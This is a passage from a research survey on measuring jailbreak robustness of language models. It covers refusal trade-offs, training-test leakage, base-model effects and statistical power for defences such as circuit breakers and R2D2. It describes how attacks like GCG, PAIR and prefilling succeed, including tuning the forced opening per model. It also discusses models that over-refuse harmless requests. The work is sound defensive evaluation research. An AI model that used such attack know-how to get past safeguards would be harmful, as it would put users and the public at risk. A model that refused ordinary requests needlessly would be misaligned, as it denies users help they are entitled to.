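A researcher who wants a single score has to decide how much over-refusal a lower ASR is worth. Suppose a share q of all requests are attacks, and one harmful answer is as bad as w needless refusals. A defence that lowers the ASR by ΔA and raises the refusal rate on harmless requests by ΔR is then worthwhile if

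$$q\,w\,\Delta A > (1-q)\,\Delta R .$$

Circuit breakers on Llama 3 lowered the average attack success rate over the ten attack settings in the original tests by 34.3 points and raised refusals on WildChat by 4.0 points. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, this trade is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 117 times as bad as a needless refusal. If one in 100 is an attack, 12 times is enough. These figures rely on the original attacks, some of which later work improved on, but they show that whether the trade is worthwhile depends strongly on who uses the model.

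Many papers use an exchange rate without discussing it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) averages XSTest compliance with ten times the MT-Bench score, so one MT-Bench point counts as much as ten percentage points of compliance. Irpan and colleagues chose their training settings by the harmonic mean of safety s and the share of harmless requests answered, h:

$$F_1 = \frac{2sh}{s+h}.$$

Under this formula, one extra point of safety is worth (h/s)² points of compliance, where s is safety and h is compliance. Before training, Gemini had an average safety of 42.5% and compliance of 93.8% on the final tests, so a point of safety was worth nearly five points of compliance. After consistency training, safety was 94.3% and compliance 75.5%, so a point of safety was worth only about 0.6 points of compliance. A model can therefore raise its score early on by giving up a lot of compliance for a little safety,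 and Irpan and colleagues partly blame the formula for their chosen model's over-refusal. Other settings gave smaller safety gains but lost less compliance.

### Requests that developers classify differently

All these comparisons assume agreement on which requests are harmless. Agreement is difficult for dual-use requests, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a security engineer and a criminal might both ask how a known software flaw works. One developer may count refusing this question as over-refusal, while another may require the refusal.

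Whether dual-use prompts count as harmless can change which model has the higher over-refusal rate. For example, a test might have 100 borderline prompts, 20 of them dual-use. Model A refuses all 20 and two others, and model B refuses four of the 20 and eight others. If the dual-use prompts count as harmless, A's over-refusal rate is 22% and B's is 12%. If the test leaves them out, A's rate is 2.5% and B's is 10%. A developer who considers the dual-use prompts harmful would also count the 16 that B answered as safety failures.

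Researchers can report dual-use requests separately, or score them under each developer's written policy. Labeling each response as either refusal or compliance may still be too crude, because a good answer could explain a vulnerability in general terms and leave out the working attack. Chua and colleagues' judge classified mixed responses by whether the refusal or the compliance was longer, which is weak evidence of whether a response included the useful part.

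### Different deployments, different limits

One objection to requiring equal compliance is that developers don't all want the same balance between refusing and complying. A homework service for children can refuse many questions about drugs that a service for doctors has to answer. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that practitioners may prefer different trade-offs, and they look for methods that improve the range of available choices.

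This is a good reason not to impose one compliance rate on everyone, but it doesn't justify reporting ASR without over-refusal. The homework service still needs to know which method has the lowest ASR at the over-refusal rate it will accept. Developers can also adjust a model's behavior after training with a system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses and have less effect on its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A method that only makes a model more cautious may therefore offer little that a developer couldn't get from a stricter system prompt.

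## Overlap between training data and tests

A defended model can also get a low attack success rate (ASR) because its training resembled the test. Some resemblance is unavoidable, since defending against jailbreaks means training on something like them. The resemblance becomes leakage when it gives the model an advantage on the test that doesn't carry over to the wider range of requests or attacks covered by the researcher's claim. If the advantage does carry over, the model has generalised, which is the purpose of the training.

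### Five kinds of overlap

1. The same request appears in training and in the test. This is leakage for nearly any claim, because attackers can ask for things that are not in a benchmark.
2. The requests differ but concern the same kind of harm, such as fraud. This is usually legitimate, because developers know which harms they want refused and should train on them.
3. The test's attacks aim for an opening that the model learned to avoid. This is mostly leakage, since an attacker can easily aim for a different opening.
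4. Training and test use the same kind of attack. This is legitimate if the claim is that the model resists that attack, and leakage if the claim is that it resists jailbreaks in general.
5. The same judge selects the training data and scores the test. This is leakage, because any mistakes the judge makes in selection can recur in the scoring.

Overlap in the categories of harm can still be a confound. Zou and colleagues trained a separate circuit breaker model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. The models resisted attacks well in the category they had trained on. Their robustness in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data, and training on broad categories carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Two developers could therefore apply circuit breakers to the same base model and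 get different attack success rates on a test about fraud, only because one of them had more fraud in the training data. The extra robustness would be real, but it would come from the data rather than the method.

The fifth kind of overlap, using the same judge to select training prompts and score the test, is harder to notice. Suppose a judge never flags harmful answers written as stories. Developers who use it to find dangerous prompts will not select any that lead to such stories, so the model gets no training against them. If the same judge scores the test, it misses the stories again. New requests would not reveal the problem, but a different judge might. Hu and colleagues trained DAT on HarmBench behaviours and tested it on JailbreakBench, but used the StrongREJECT judge in both roles.

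### Test suites with common ancestors

Public test suites reuse each other's requests, so two suites may not be independent. About 55 of JailbreakBench's 100 requests are original. Another 27 come from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it, and the rest come from older sets such as AdvBench.

Suppose a developer trains on those older sets and tests on JailbreakBench. If the model refuses all 45 borrowed requests and attacks succeed on 40% of the 55 original ones, the overall ASR is 22%, although 40% is the better estimate for new requests. Reporting results on the original requests separately would reveal the 40% rate, but with only 55 requests its standard error is almost 7 points.

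For HARC, their 2026 method, Chua and colleagues used 300 requests from AdvBench, a 2023 benchmark, to locate the model's internal directions for harm and refusal. That is more than half of AdvBench, so a later test of HARC on AdvBench should use only the remaining requests.

Readers often can't check for overlap. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger sets, in many cases without properly documenting which requests were chosen or why.

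The four main methods from 2024 overlap with common tests in different ways:

| Method | Harmful training data | Closest overlap with common tests |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | A pool of 180 attacks that GCG keeps improving | GCG and similar suffix searches |
| CAT | HarmBench's adversarial training data | HarmBench's style of request and stock openings |
| LAT | Model-written requests based on AdvBench | AdvBench, and JailbreakBench requests taken from it |
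| Circuit breakers | Model-written requests and answers | XSTest, through the retain data |

Zou and colleagues also chose the training settings for circuit breakers by trying them on ready-made attacks from HarmBench's validation set. This is a normal use of a validation set, but it favours settings that work well on HarmBench, which they also used for their main tests.

### R2D2 and PAIR

R2D2 trained against GCG, and its results show how much the choice of test attack can matter. Zou and colleagues compared it with circuit breakers on Mistral 7B:

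| Attack | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| AutoDAN | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP prompts transferred from another model | 68.7% | 17.5% |

R2D2 would rank first in a paper that used only GCG and last, by 37 points, in one that used only PAIR. The two models had different starting points, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the training methods alone. But R2D2's advantage also depended on the attack in the closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, where it was 64 points under GCG and 11 under PAIR.

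R2D2 resists GCG better than it resists PAIR, likely because GCG leaves the request readable and adds a strange suffix, so a model can learn to refuse the request and ignore the suffix. PAIR rewrites the request itself, so the model has to recognise the harm in new wording, and R2D2's training gave it little practice at that.

R2D2 also resisted one attack that it had not trained on. When Zou and colleagues translated the requests into six other languages, 4.7% succeeded against R2D2 and 7.3% against circuit breakers. However, translation was a weak attack in this test. The plain English requests succeeded more often, both on R2D2 (16.5%) and on the original Mistral model (57.8%, compared with 34.1% when translated). The low rate is therefore weak evidence that R2D2's robustness generalises.

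### An opening that models learned to avoid

Models trained with circuit breakers, CAT and LAT were extremely unlikely to open with the stock phrase of agreement that GCG usually targets, even when Beyer and colleagues asked them for a harmless blog post. A model has no safety reason to avoid agreeing to that request, so the training seems to have made the phrase itself unlikely, whatever the request.

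The suspected cause, similar openings in the training data, fits how the methods work. CAT and LAT have an away loss that makes harmful answers, including their first words, less likely. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's activations on harmful answers, which may begin the same way. But the test used only one request, and nobody retrained the models with other openings to check the suspected cause.

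On harmful requests, GCG tries to make this same phrase likely, so it starts further from its goal on these models and may run out of steps. A fairer comparison would set the attack's target separately for each model, using an opening that the model often gives in harmless answers. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks were more successful when the opening suited the target model.

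Overlap between training data and tests may help explain why prefilling rarely succeeded against circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues began every prefilled answer with a generic phrase of agreement, and they note that a more specific beginning can work better. Some of the measured resistance may therefore be specific to that phrase.

### XSTest in the retain data

Overlap can also distort measurements of over-refusal. The retain data for circuit breakers includes XSTest, so the method trains the model to keep its original behaviour on those prompts. This is a sensible way to keep a model useful, but the model's XSTest score can't be compared with those of methods that never trained on XSTest.

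Zou and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring over-refusal on WildChat, where refusals rose by 4 points on Llama 3 8B. In the later comparison by Chua and colleagues, circuit breakers barely changed the refusal rate on XSTest. Given the overlap, we would expect refusals to increase on unfamiliar requests but hardly at all on XSTest. However, the two studies used different base models and different ways of detecting refusals, and Chua and colleagues may not have used the original retain data.

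Refusals on CoCoNot fell slightly with circuit breakers, but this may not be an independent check. Beyer and colleagues describe 1,306 of CoCoNot's prompts as similar to those in XSTest, so training on XSTest could help on both. WildChat's real conversations are a better check, although few of them resemble harmful requests closely enough to provoke a refusal.

### Newer models and exposure to HarmBench

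Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of commercial models. HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so a newer model may do well because its developer trained it on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues investigated this in two experiments.

In the first, they built a new set of harmful requests, filtered to have little overlap with HarmBench in wording or meaning, and ran the same 13 attacks on both sets. In the second, they fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench to see whether exposure to it could make them as robust as newer models. The table gives average ASRs, calculated from their published results for each attack.

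| Models | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, original | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two, fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

Xu and colleagues report that the attack success rate was 40.2% lower for the newer models on HarmBench and 36.0% lower on the new requests, and that fine-tuning lowered it by 27.9% and 26.1%, respectively. The table shows that these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 67%, 61%, 47% and 44%, in the same order.

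They conclude that the newer models' robustness comes mainly from better data, alignment training and red teaming, not from leakage. The first experiment supports the conclusion about leakage. If the advantage of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had come only from memorising HarmBench's requests, it should have disappeared on new ones, but it shrank by only about 4 points.

The second experiment makes the first less conclusive. Fine-tuning on HarmBench helped almost as much on the new requests as on HarmBench itself, so a newer model could do well on the new requests because it had trained on HarmBench. Fine-tuning also produced a drop of 27.9 points, more than two-thirds of the 40.2-point gap between the older and newer models. Xu and colleagues stress that the fine-tuned models remained less robust than the newer ones. This suggests that exposure to HarmBench was not the whole explanation,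 but it may still explain much of the gap.

If the benefit of training on data that overlaps with HarmBench carries over to new requests, it is generalisation and users gain from it. The HarmBench score would then describe the checkpoint fairly, but it would still be poor evidence for a new alignment method, because ordinary fine-tuning on a public benchmark might have achieved much of the same result.

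There are also problems with the numbers. The 13 rates for the fine-tuned Qwen model on new requests are identical to the 13 for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, which is almost certainly a copying error. This matters because the similar averages of 27.9 and 26.1 hide very different results for the two models:

| Fall in ASR after fine-tuning | HarmBench | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 points | 18 points |
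| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 points | 34 points |

The error seems more likely to be in Qwen's column than in Mistral's. If so, only Mistral's results are usable, and about half of Mistral's gain did not carry over to other requests, which would mean that leakage was substantial. If the error is in Mistral's column, only Qwen's results are usable, and fine-tuning on HarmBench helped more on other requests than on HarmBench itself, which is harder to explain.

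The choice of newer models also matters, because the 40.2 and 36.0 figures cover only o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the most robust models tested. In Xu and colleagues' larger group of four older and five newer models, the newer models' average advantage was 15 points on HarmBench but only 6 on the new requests. This comparison is also uncertain, because the paper gives two sets of results for the original Qwen model on the new requests, averaging 52% and 62%.

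The experiment also treats Qwen2.5 7B as a model from before HarmBench, which is doubtful because its technical report dates from December 2024. If the model had already been trained on HarmBench, the experiment would underestimate the effect of exposure. Both sets of requests were tested with the same 13 attacks, so using new requests can't show whether a developer had trained against those attacks.

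### Safeguards and their blind spots

The most basic safeguard is to divide a dataset into fixed, separate parts for training and testing. Beyer and colleagues recommend that datasets come with such splits, which would also make results easier to compare. But the two parts usually share the same authors, style and kinds of harm. In HarmBench, they also share the stock opening, so a model can learn to avoid it during training and do better on the test as a result.

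Filters can remove training examples that are too similar to the test. Zou and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share, and removed examples that scored above 0.3 against any of HarmBench's standard requests. This catches copies and light edits but can miss paraphrases. For example, "Write a business model for a fake charity" and "How could someone run a sham nonprofit for profit?" have no two-word phrase in common, so their BLEU score would be near 0.

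Filters that match runs of words can also remove too much. Beyer and colleagues mention HarmfulQA, a dataset in which 20 prompts share one sentence pattern and differ only in the harmful goal. BLEU could score these prompts as near-duplicates despite their different goals.

A semantic filter compares meanings instead, usually by measuring the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. It can catch the charity paraphrase, but someone has to choose the similarity threshold. A strict threshold may remove nearly all the training examples about fraud, so the test would measure how well the model handles an unfamiliar kind of harm. Both kinds of filter also remove overlap only with the tests they check. The BLEU filter for circuit breakers checked for overlap with HarmBench but not with the original requests in JailbreakBench.

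The attacks used in a test can also overlap with those used in training. To avoid this, researchers can keep whole families of attack for the test, but it is hard to decide what counts as a family. AutoDAN writes readable prompts and GCG adds strange suffixes, so they look unrelated, but both are designed to make the model begin its reply with the same supplied opening. A model that had learned to avoid that opening could resist both, and a researcher might mistake this for generalisation to a new kind of attack.

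Irpan and colleagues guarded against overlap in several ways when they tested consistency training. They trained on HarmBench requests, chose their settings on HarmBench and OR-Bench, and measured final attack success rates on ClearHarm and WildGuardTest, using some jailbreak types that were absent from training. However, their main results pool these with types that were used in training, and separate rates would show how much of the gain depended on having trained on the same types. Their judge was a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models they trained, so the judge and the trained model may have made some of the same mistakes about what counts as harmful.

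Any public test set can end up in later training data. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose releasing new test requests regularly, such as every quarter. This helps against memorised requests, but the new ones may be easier or harder than the old. In the larger comparison by Xu and colleagues, the four older models had an average ASR of 55% on HarmBench and 48% on the new requests. A defence tested only on the new requests would have had an advantage of about 6 points over one tested only on HarmBench, from the requests alone. Researchers would have to rerun the older defences on each new set, which is possible when the weights are public but not when a company has withdrawn the model.

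## The choice of base model

Part of a defended model's robustness comes from its base model. Anyone who compares two released checkpoints is therefore also comparing their base models, and it isn't always obvious which base models were used.

### Where the released checkpoints came from

R2D2 and the chat model Zephyr 7B share only training code and a pretrained ancestor, Mistral 7B, but R2D2's name misleadingly suggests that it is a further-trained Zephyr. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released it as *zephyr_7b_r2d2*, with a description file of only 21 bytes, and Mazeika and colleagues call it "Zephyr 7B + R2D2".

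Zephyr is an imperfect baseline for R2D2 because its developers also trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, a stage that R2D2 skipped. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Zephyr 7B β*, the developers removed the built-in alignment from the training data because this made the model more helpful. Zephyr complied with 83% of HarmBench's self-contained requests when asked directly, compared with 46% for Mistral's own chat model. A cleaner baseline would be pretrained Mistral 7B after the same 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, without the attacks and their associated losses.

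With Mistral's chat model as the baseline instead of Zephyr, R2D2's gain against GCG stays at 64 points, but its gain against PAIR falls from 11 points to 4.5.

Mazeika and colleagues compared R2D2 with Zephyr for robustness but with Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 for usefulness. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench and Mistral scored 6.5, a loss of half a point. Zephyr's model card lists a score of 7.34, which would make the loss 1.3 points. Zou and colleagues report 7.60 for the same Mistral model, which would make it 1.6. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, but this choice of baselines makes R2D2 look better on both counts.

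The lineage of circuit-breaker models is simpler, and the model card for *Llama 3 8B Instruct RR* identifies its base model. However, Zou and colleagues' results table lists R2D2 under the heading Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, although R2D2 was not trained from that model. A reader could easily assume that the columns compare two defenses applied to the same base model.

The base model can matter as much as the defence. The original Llama 3 resisted two attacks about as well as Mistral with circuit breakers. PAIR succeeded on 18.7% of requests against the original Llama 3 and 23.3% against the defended Mistral, while TAP prompts transferred from another model succeeded on 17.4% and 17.5%. However, prefilling succeeded on 84.9% of requests against the original Llama 3 and 4.9% against the defended Mistral.

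### Measuring the change from the base model

To separate a method's effect from its starting point, one can measure the change from its own base model. Let r₀(b) be the attack success rate (ASR) on base model b, and r_m(b) the ASR after applying method m. The change in percentage points and the relative change are

$$\Delta_m(b) = r_0(b) - r_m(b), \qquad \nu_m(b) = \frac{r_0(b)-r_m(b)}{r_0(b)}.$$

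Xu and colleagues call the relative change the defence success rate. The final rate, the change in points and the relative change can each favour a different method:

| Invented results | Base model's ASR | Final ASR | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A on model P | 80% | 20% | 60 | 75% |
| Method B on model Q | 40% | 6% | 34 | 85% |
| Method C on model R | 10% | 3% | 7 | 70% |

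C has the lowest final rate, A the largest change in points, and B the largest relative change. Someone choosing among the finished models needs the final rate. Defending a fourth model requires knowing whether the change in points or the relative change would stay the same for that model, which can't be determined from these numbers.

A method that lowers the attack success rate by 60 points on one model can't do the same on a model that starts at 10%. The relative reduction could carry over, if the method blocks the same share of successful attacks on every model. The original results for circuit breakers roughly fit this. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. The drop in points was almost twice as large on Mistral (67 against 34), but the relative reductions were similar, at 87% and 90%.

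Relative changes become unreliable when the base model already refuses well. With 100 requests and a starting attack success rate of 4%, a method that halves the rate and one that cuts it to a quarter differ by a single request. Starting from 80%, they differ by 20 requests. Circuit breakers reduced AutoDAN's success rate to zero on both base models, but the starting rate was 93.4% on Mistral and only 3.7% on Llama 3, where almost any defence might have done the same. A stronger attack can make methods easier to compare by raising the starting rate. On Llama 3, circuit breakers reduced the success rate of prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%.

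If both methods start from the same base model, r₀ is the same for both, and the two methods rank in the same order on all three measures.

### When the order depends on the base model

A method may help one base model more than another, which statisticians call an interaction. For methods A and B on base models P and Q, its size in percentage points is

$$I = \big[r_A(P)-r_B(P)\big] - \big[r_A(Q)-r_B(Q)\big].$$

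If I is zero, the gap between the methods is the same on both models. A nonzero value may mean only that one model had more room to improve, as with circuit breakers on Mistral. A reversal, where A is the better method on P and the worse one on Q, is more serious because converting points to relative changes can't remove it.

Xu and colleagues compared circuit breakers with SelfReminder, a system prompt that reminds the model to be safe, and found that which defence did better depended on the base model. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers had the higher defence success rate against all 13 attacks. On Llama 3 8B, SelfReminder had the higher rate against 11 attacks, tied on one and was lower on one. Averaged over the attacks, the rates for circuit breakers and SelfReminder were 71% and 31% on Mistral, and 77% and 91% on Llama 3. They think the reminder does little for Mistral because Mistral has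 weaker safety training.

Some of the differences on Llama 3 are tiny in absolute terms. Best-of-N jailbreaking succeeded on only 11% of requests without a defence, so defence success rates of 100% and 91% mean final ASRs of 0% and 1%. The difference is large for CodeAttacker, which presents requests as code and succeeded on about 4% of them with the reminder and 41% with circuit breakers. The reminder may also have caused over-refusal, which the study's maths and logic tests of usefulness would miss.

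Some rankings stayed the same across base models. Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads the model's internal states, beat circuit breakers against 11 of the 13 attacks on each model.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) compared CAT with their own variant, ER-CAT, on six base models. ER-CAT adds a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They tested each model with 100 requests and six attacks, and sent every attack prompt five times. They measured usefulness by the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval against an older reference model. The ASRs in the table are averages over the six attacks.

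| Base model | Original ASR | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness, CAT | Usefulness, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 41.8% | 40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 45.7% | 29.7% |

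CAT had a lower attack success rate than ER-CAT against all six attacks on Vicuna, but a higher one against all six on Llama 2. A paper that tested only one of these models could have reported a consistent win for either method, depending on which model it used.

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. This is plausible for Llama 2, where it halved the ASR at a small cost, and for Vicuna, where it gave up 3 points of robustness for 28 points of usefulness. But on Llama 3.1 it lost 16 points of usefulness with no gain in average robustness. (The text of the paper calls this model Llama 3 8B Instruct, a different base model from the one in its tables.)

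The original ASR doesn't predict which method will end up with the lower ASR. Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 started within about a point of each other, yet ER-CAT clearly had a lower ASR than CAT only on Llama 2. CAT's relative reductions in ASR were 72%, 42% and 90%, respectively, so a constant relative change, which fitted circuit breakers fairly well, would have been a bad assumption here.

The smaller gaps may not be real interactions. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 16.4% when ER-CAT's penalty had a weight of 0.5, 30.0% at 0.6, and 17.0% at 0.8. The adversarial loss also had a weight of 0.5 in CAT but 0.1 in ER-CAT, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between the two methods.

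### A study of 150 models

Base models differ in data, architecture, size and safety training all at once, so it is hard to tell which of these matters. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) held the architecture and safety training fixed in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 25 data recipes, each a pretraining corpus with its own sources and filtering. For each recipe, they used three 1-billion-parameter models pretrained separately with different random seeds. They then gave each of these 75 base models the same chat and safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

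Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every prompt, the researchers calculated the share of coherent responses that a judge did not label as refusals. They then correlated these shares between pairs of models, with a correction for the noise of having only 20 responses:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}.$$

Here r is the ordinary correlation between models a and b, and ρ_a and ρ_b measure how consistent each model's results are across its own samples. A corrected correlation of 1 would mean the two models have the same pattern of weak and strong prompts.

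| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Even unrelated models correlate fairly well, partly because some jailbreak templates work on nearly everything and some requests are easy to refuse. On the prompts built from such templates, removing the average effects of template and request widened the gap in correlation from 0.210 to 0.525 between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe.

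Pretraining with the same data, code and seed does not guarantee a model with the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and small differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations produced different models. After safety training, the models' weaknesses correlated at 0.844 across the three runs. That is much closer to the 0.814 for models pretrained with the same recipe from different seeds than to the 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Two laboratories that want the same base model therefore need to use the same weights.

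A model's data affects how often it breaks more than it affects which prompts break it. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them incorrectly 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

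As an estimate of its recipe's average, a single model's overall rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two models from separate runs of the same recipe would then have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If someone applied a different defence to each model, a 5-point gap could come entirely from the base models.

Rankings of attacks changed too. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed in the order of their safety training examples, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a second pretraining run of the same recipe reversed their order 25.3% of the time. The strongest template on one base model may therefore be a weaker attack when used to test a defence on another.

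Attacks still largely transfer. The 10% of prompts that worked best against one model succeeded only about 7% less often against a model from another run of the same training recipe.

The study is limited as evidence about robustness training. No model had more than 1 billion parameters, although the gap was also present at 150 and 300 million. All of the models received ordinary safety training, so we can't tell from the results whether CAT or circuit breakers would help some pretraining runs more than others. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data in one recipe, and the gap between sharing a run and sharing only a recipe barely changed, from 0.175 to 0.178.

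The judge also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Human labels on four models confirmed that models from the same run were more alike, but the difference was smaller than with the judge's labels (0.156 versus 0.203).

### From older models to current ones

Much of the evidence on robustness training comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024. It is uncertain whether the rankings of training methods hold on current models, partly because these differ so much from one another. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 13 attacks had an average attack success rate of 16.8% on o1-mini, which leaves a defence little room to lower it. The average was 61.8% on Qwen3-235B, almost the same as the 61.9% on Mistral 7B, an older and far smaller model.

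Which attacks separate good defences from bad ones may also depend on the base model. LLM-Adaptive, which combines a template with an automated search, was the strongest attack on Llama 3 8B, with a 97% success rate. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet it succeeded only 5% of the time and ranked tenth of 13, while ReNeLLM reached 79.5%. A defence chosen for its resistance to LLM-Adaptive on Llama 3 might add almost no protection to Claude. Both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and later models may differ again.

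The order of circuit breakers and SelfReminder reversed between two open models of similar size released within about a year of each other, so a ranking of defences from one base model may not hold even on a similar one. Whether a method helps at all seems to carry over better than its rank. Circuit breakers lowered the average ASR substantially on both Mistral and Llama 3, and CAT lowered it on all six of Fu and Wang's base models, though by very different amounts.

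Anyone can test this on recent models with public weights by applying the competing methods to each and reporting the original model's ASR alongside the results. Only the developer can run the comparison on models with secret weights. Different model families would make a better test than different sizes of one family, because Mazeika and colleagues found that robustness varied little within families and a great deal between them. GCG, for example, succeeded on 30% to 38% of requests across three sizes of Llama 2 Chat and on 66% to 67% across two sizes of Vicuna.

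## Chance variation in training, attacks and decoding

Two equally good methods could get different attack success rates (ASRs) by chance, even if a researcher matched the attacks, budget, judge, compliance rate, data and base model. Randomness affects several steps between training and the final ASR, and testing on more requests reduces only some of the resulting variation.

| Source of chance | What averages it out |
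|---|---|
| Which requests happen to be in the test | More requests |
| The training seed, which fixes the order of the examples and other random choices | More training runs |
| The attack's random search | More runs of the attack |
| Sampling of the model's responses | More responses or more requests |
| A judge that labels the same text differently on different occasions | More verdicts or more requests |
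| Tiny differences in how hardware does the calculations | In testing, more responses or requests; in training, more training runs |

The training seed matters most when the claim is about a training method. A model from a lucky training run really is more robust, so testing it on 10,000 requests would only measure its robustness more precisely. Its low ASR would still be weak evidence about models trained the same way with other seeds.

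### How many requests a test needs

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. If the 150 are a random sample of the requests that matter, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%, as Beyer and colleagues calculate from the binomial distribution.

If an attack succeeds on none of 40 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends up to 8.8%. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced the method of that name, reports that none of five attacks broke the MixAT model on 40 HarmBench requests. When the test was expanded to 240 requests, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 6.7% of them.

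Comparing two models takes more requests than many tests have. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For true rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, a test at the usual 5% significance level has 80% power if each model faces

$$n = \frac{\Big[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 435 requests per model, which is more than the 400 text requests in HarmBench. With 100 requests per model, the power is only about 27%.

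This formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but researchers usually give both models the same ones. A paired test uses this by comparing the models request by request. If π_A is the share of requests broken only on model A and π_B the share broken only on model B, the difference between the two ASRs has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\pi_A+\pi_B-(\pi_A-\pi_B)^2\Big].$$

Requests that break both models or neither don't count toward π_A or π_B. Suppose 4% of requests break both models, 1% break only A and 6% break only B. The ASRs are again 5% and 10%, but the paired test needs only about 218 requests. It needs fewer requests because the two models' failures overlap, and this advantage disappears if the failures are unrelated.

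Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found reductions of about this size on many capability tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, and by 8 points for a paired test. Combining pairing with averaging over many responses per problem lowered this to 2 to 4 points. Readers can't run a paired test from two published ASRs, so papers need to release the result for each request.

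### Requests, seeds and responses in one formula

For a method claim, the number to estimate is the method's average ASR over training seeds. Suppose a researcher trains S models with different seeds and collects K responses from each model to each of n requests. The variance of the resulting average is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{request}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{S}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{decoding}}}{nSK}.$$

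The first σ² measures how much requests differ in difficulty, the second how much the true ASR differs between training runs, and the third how much results vary when the same model answers the same request repeatedly. The formula leaves out the possibility that each run has its own weak spots, as Chang and colleagues found for separate pretraining runs. Accounting for this would add a term that shrinks as nS grows.

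Adding requests does not reduce the seed term. The table shows how much this can matter for a hypothetical method with an average ASR of 20%, a request variance of 0.10, a decoding variance of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between seeds. Both designs in the table use 1,000 responses.

| Variance from | 1,000 requests, one seed | 200 requests, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.00010 | 0.00050 |
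| Seeds | 0.00160 | 0.00032 |
| Decoding | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| Total | 0.00176 | 0.00088 |
| Standard deviation | 4.2 points | 3.0 points |

The smaller set of requests gives the better estimate of the method, because with one seed even unlimited requests would leave a standard deviation of 4 points. If seeds differed by less than about 2.2 points, the design with 1,000 requests would be better. For a claim about one checkpoint, that design is always better.

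When two methods are tested on the same requests, much of the variance from the choice of requests cancels in the difference between their scores. Variance from random seeds, which does not cancel, therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

### How much training seeds change the result

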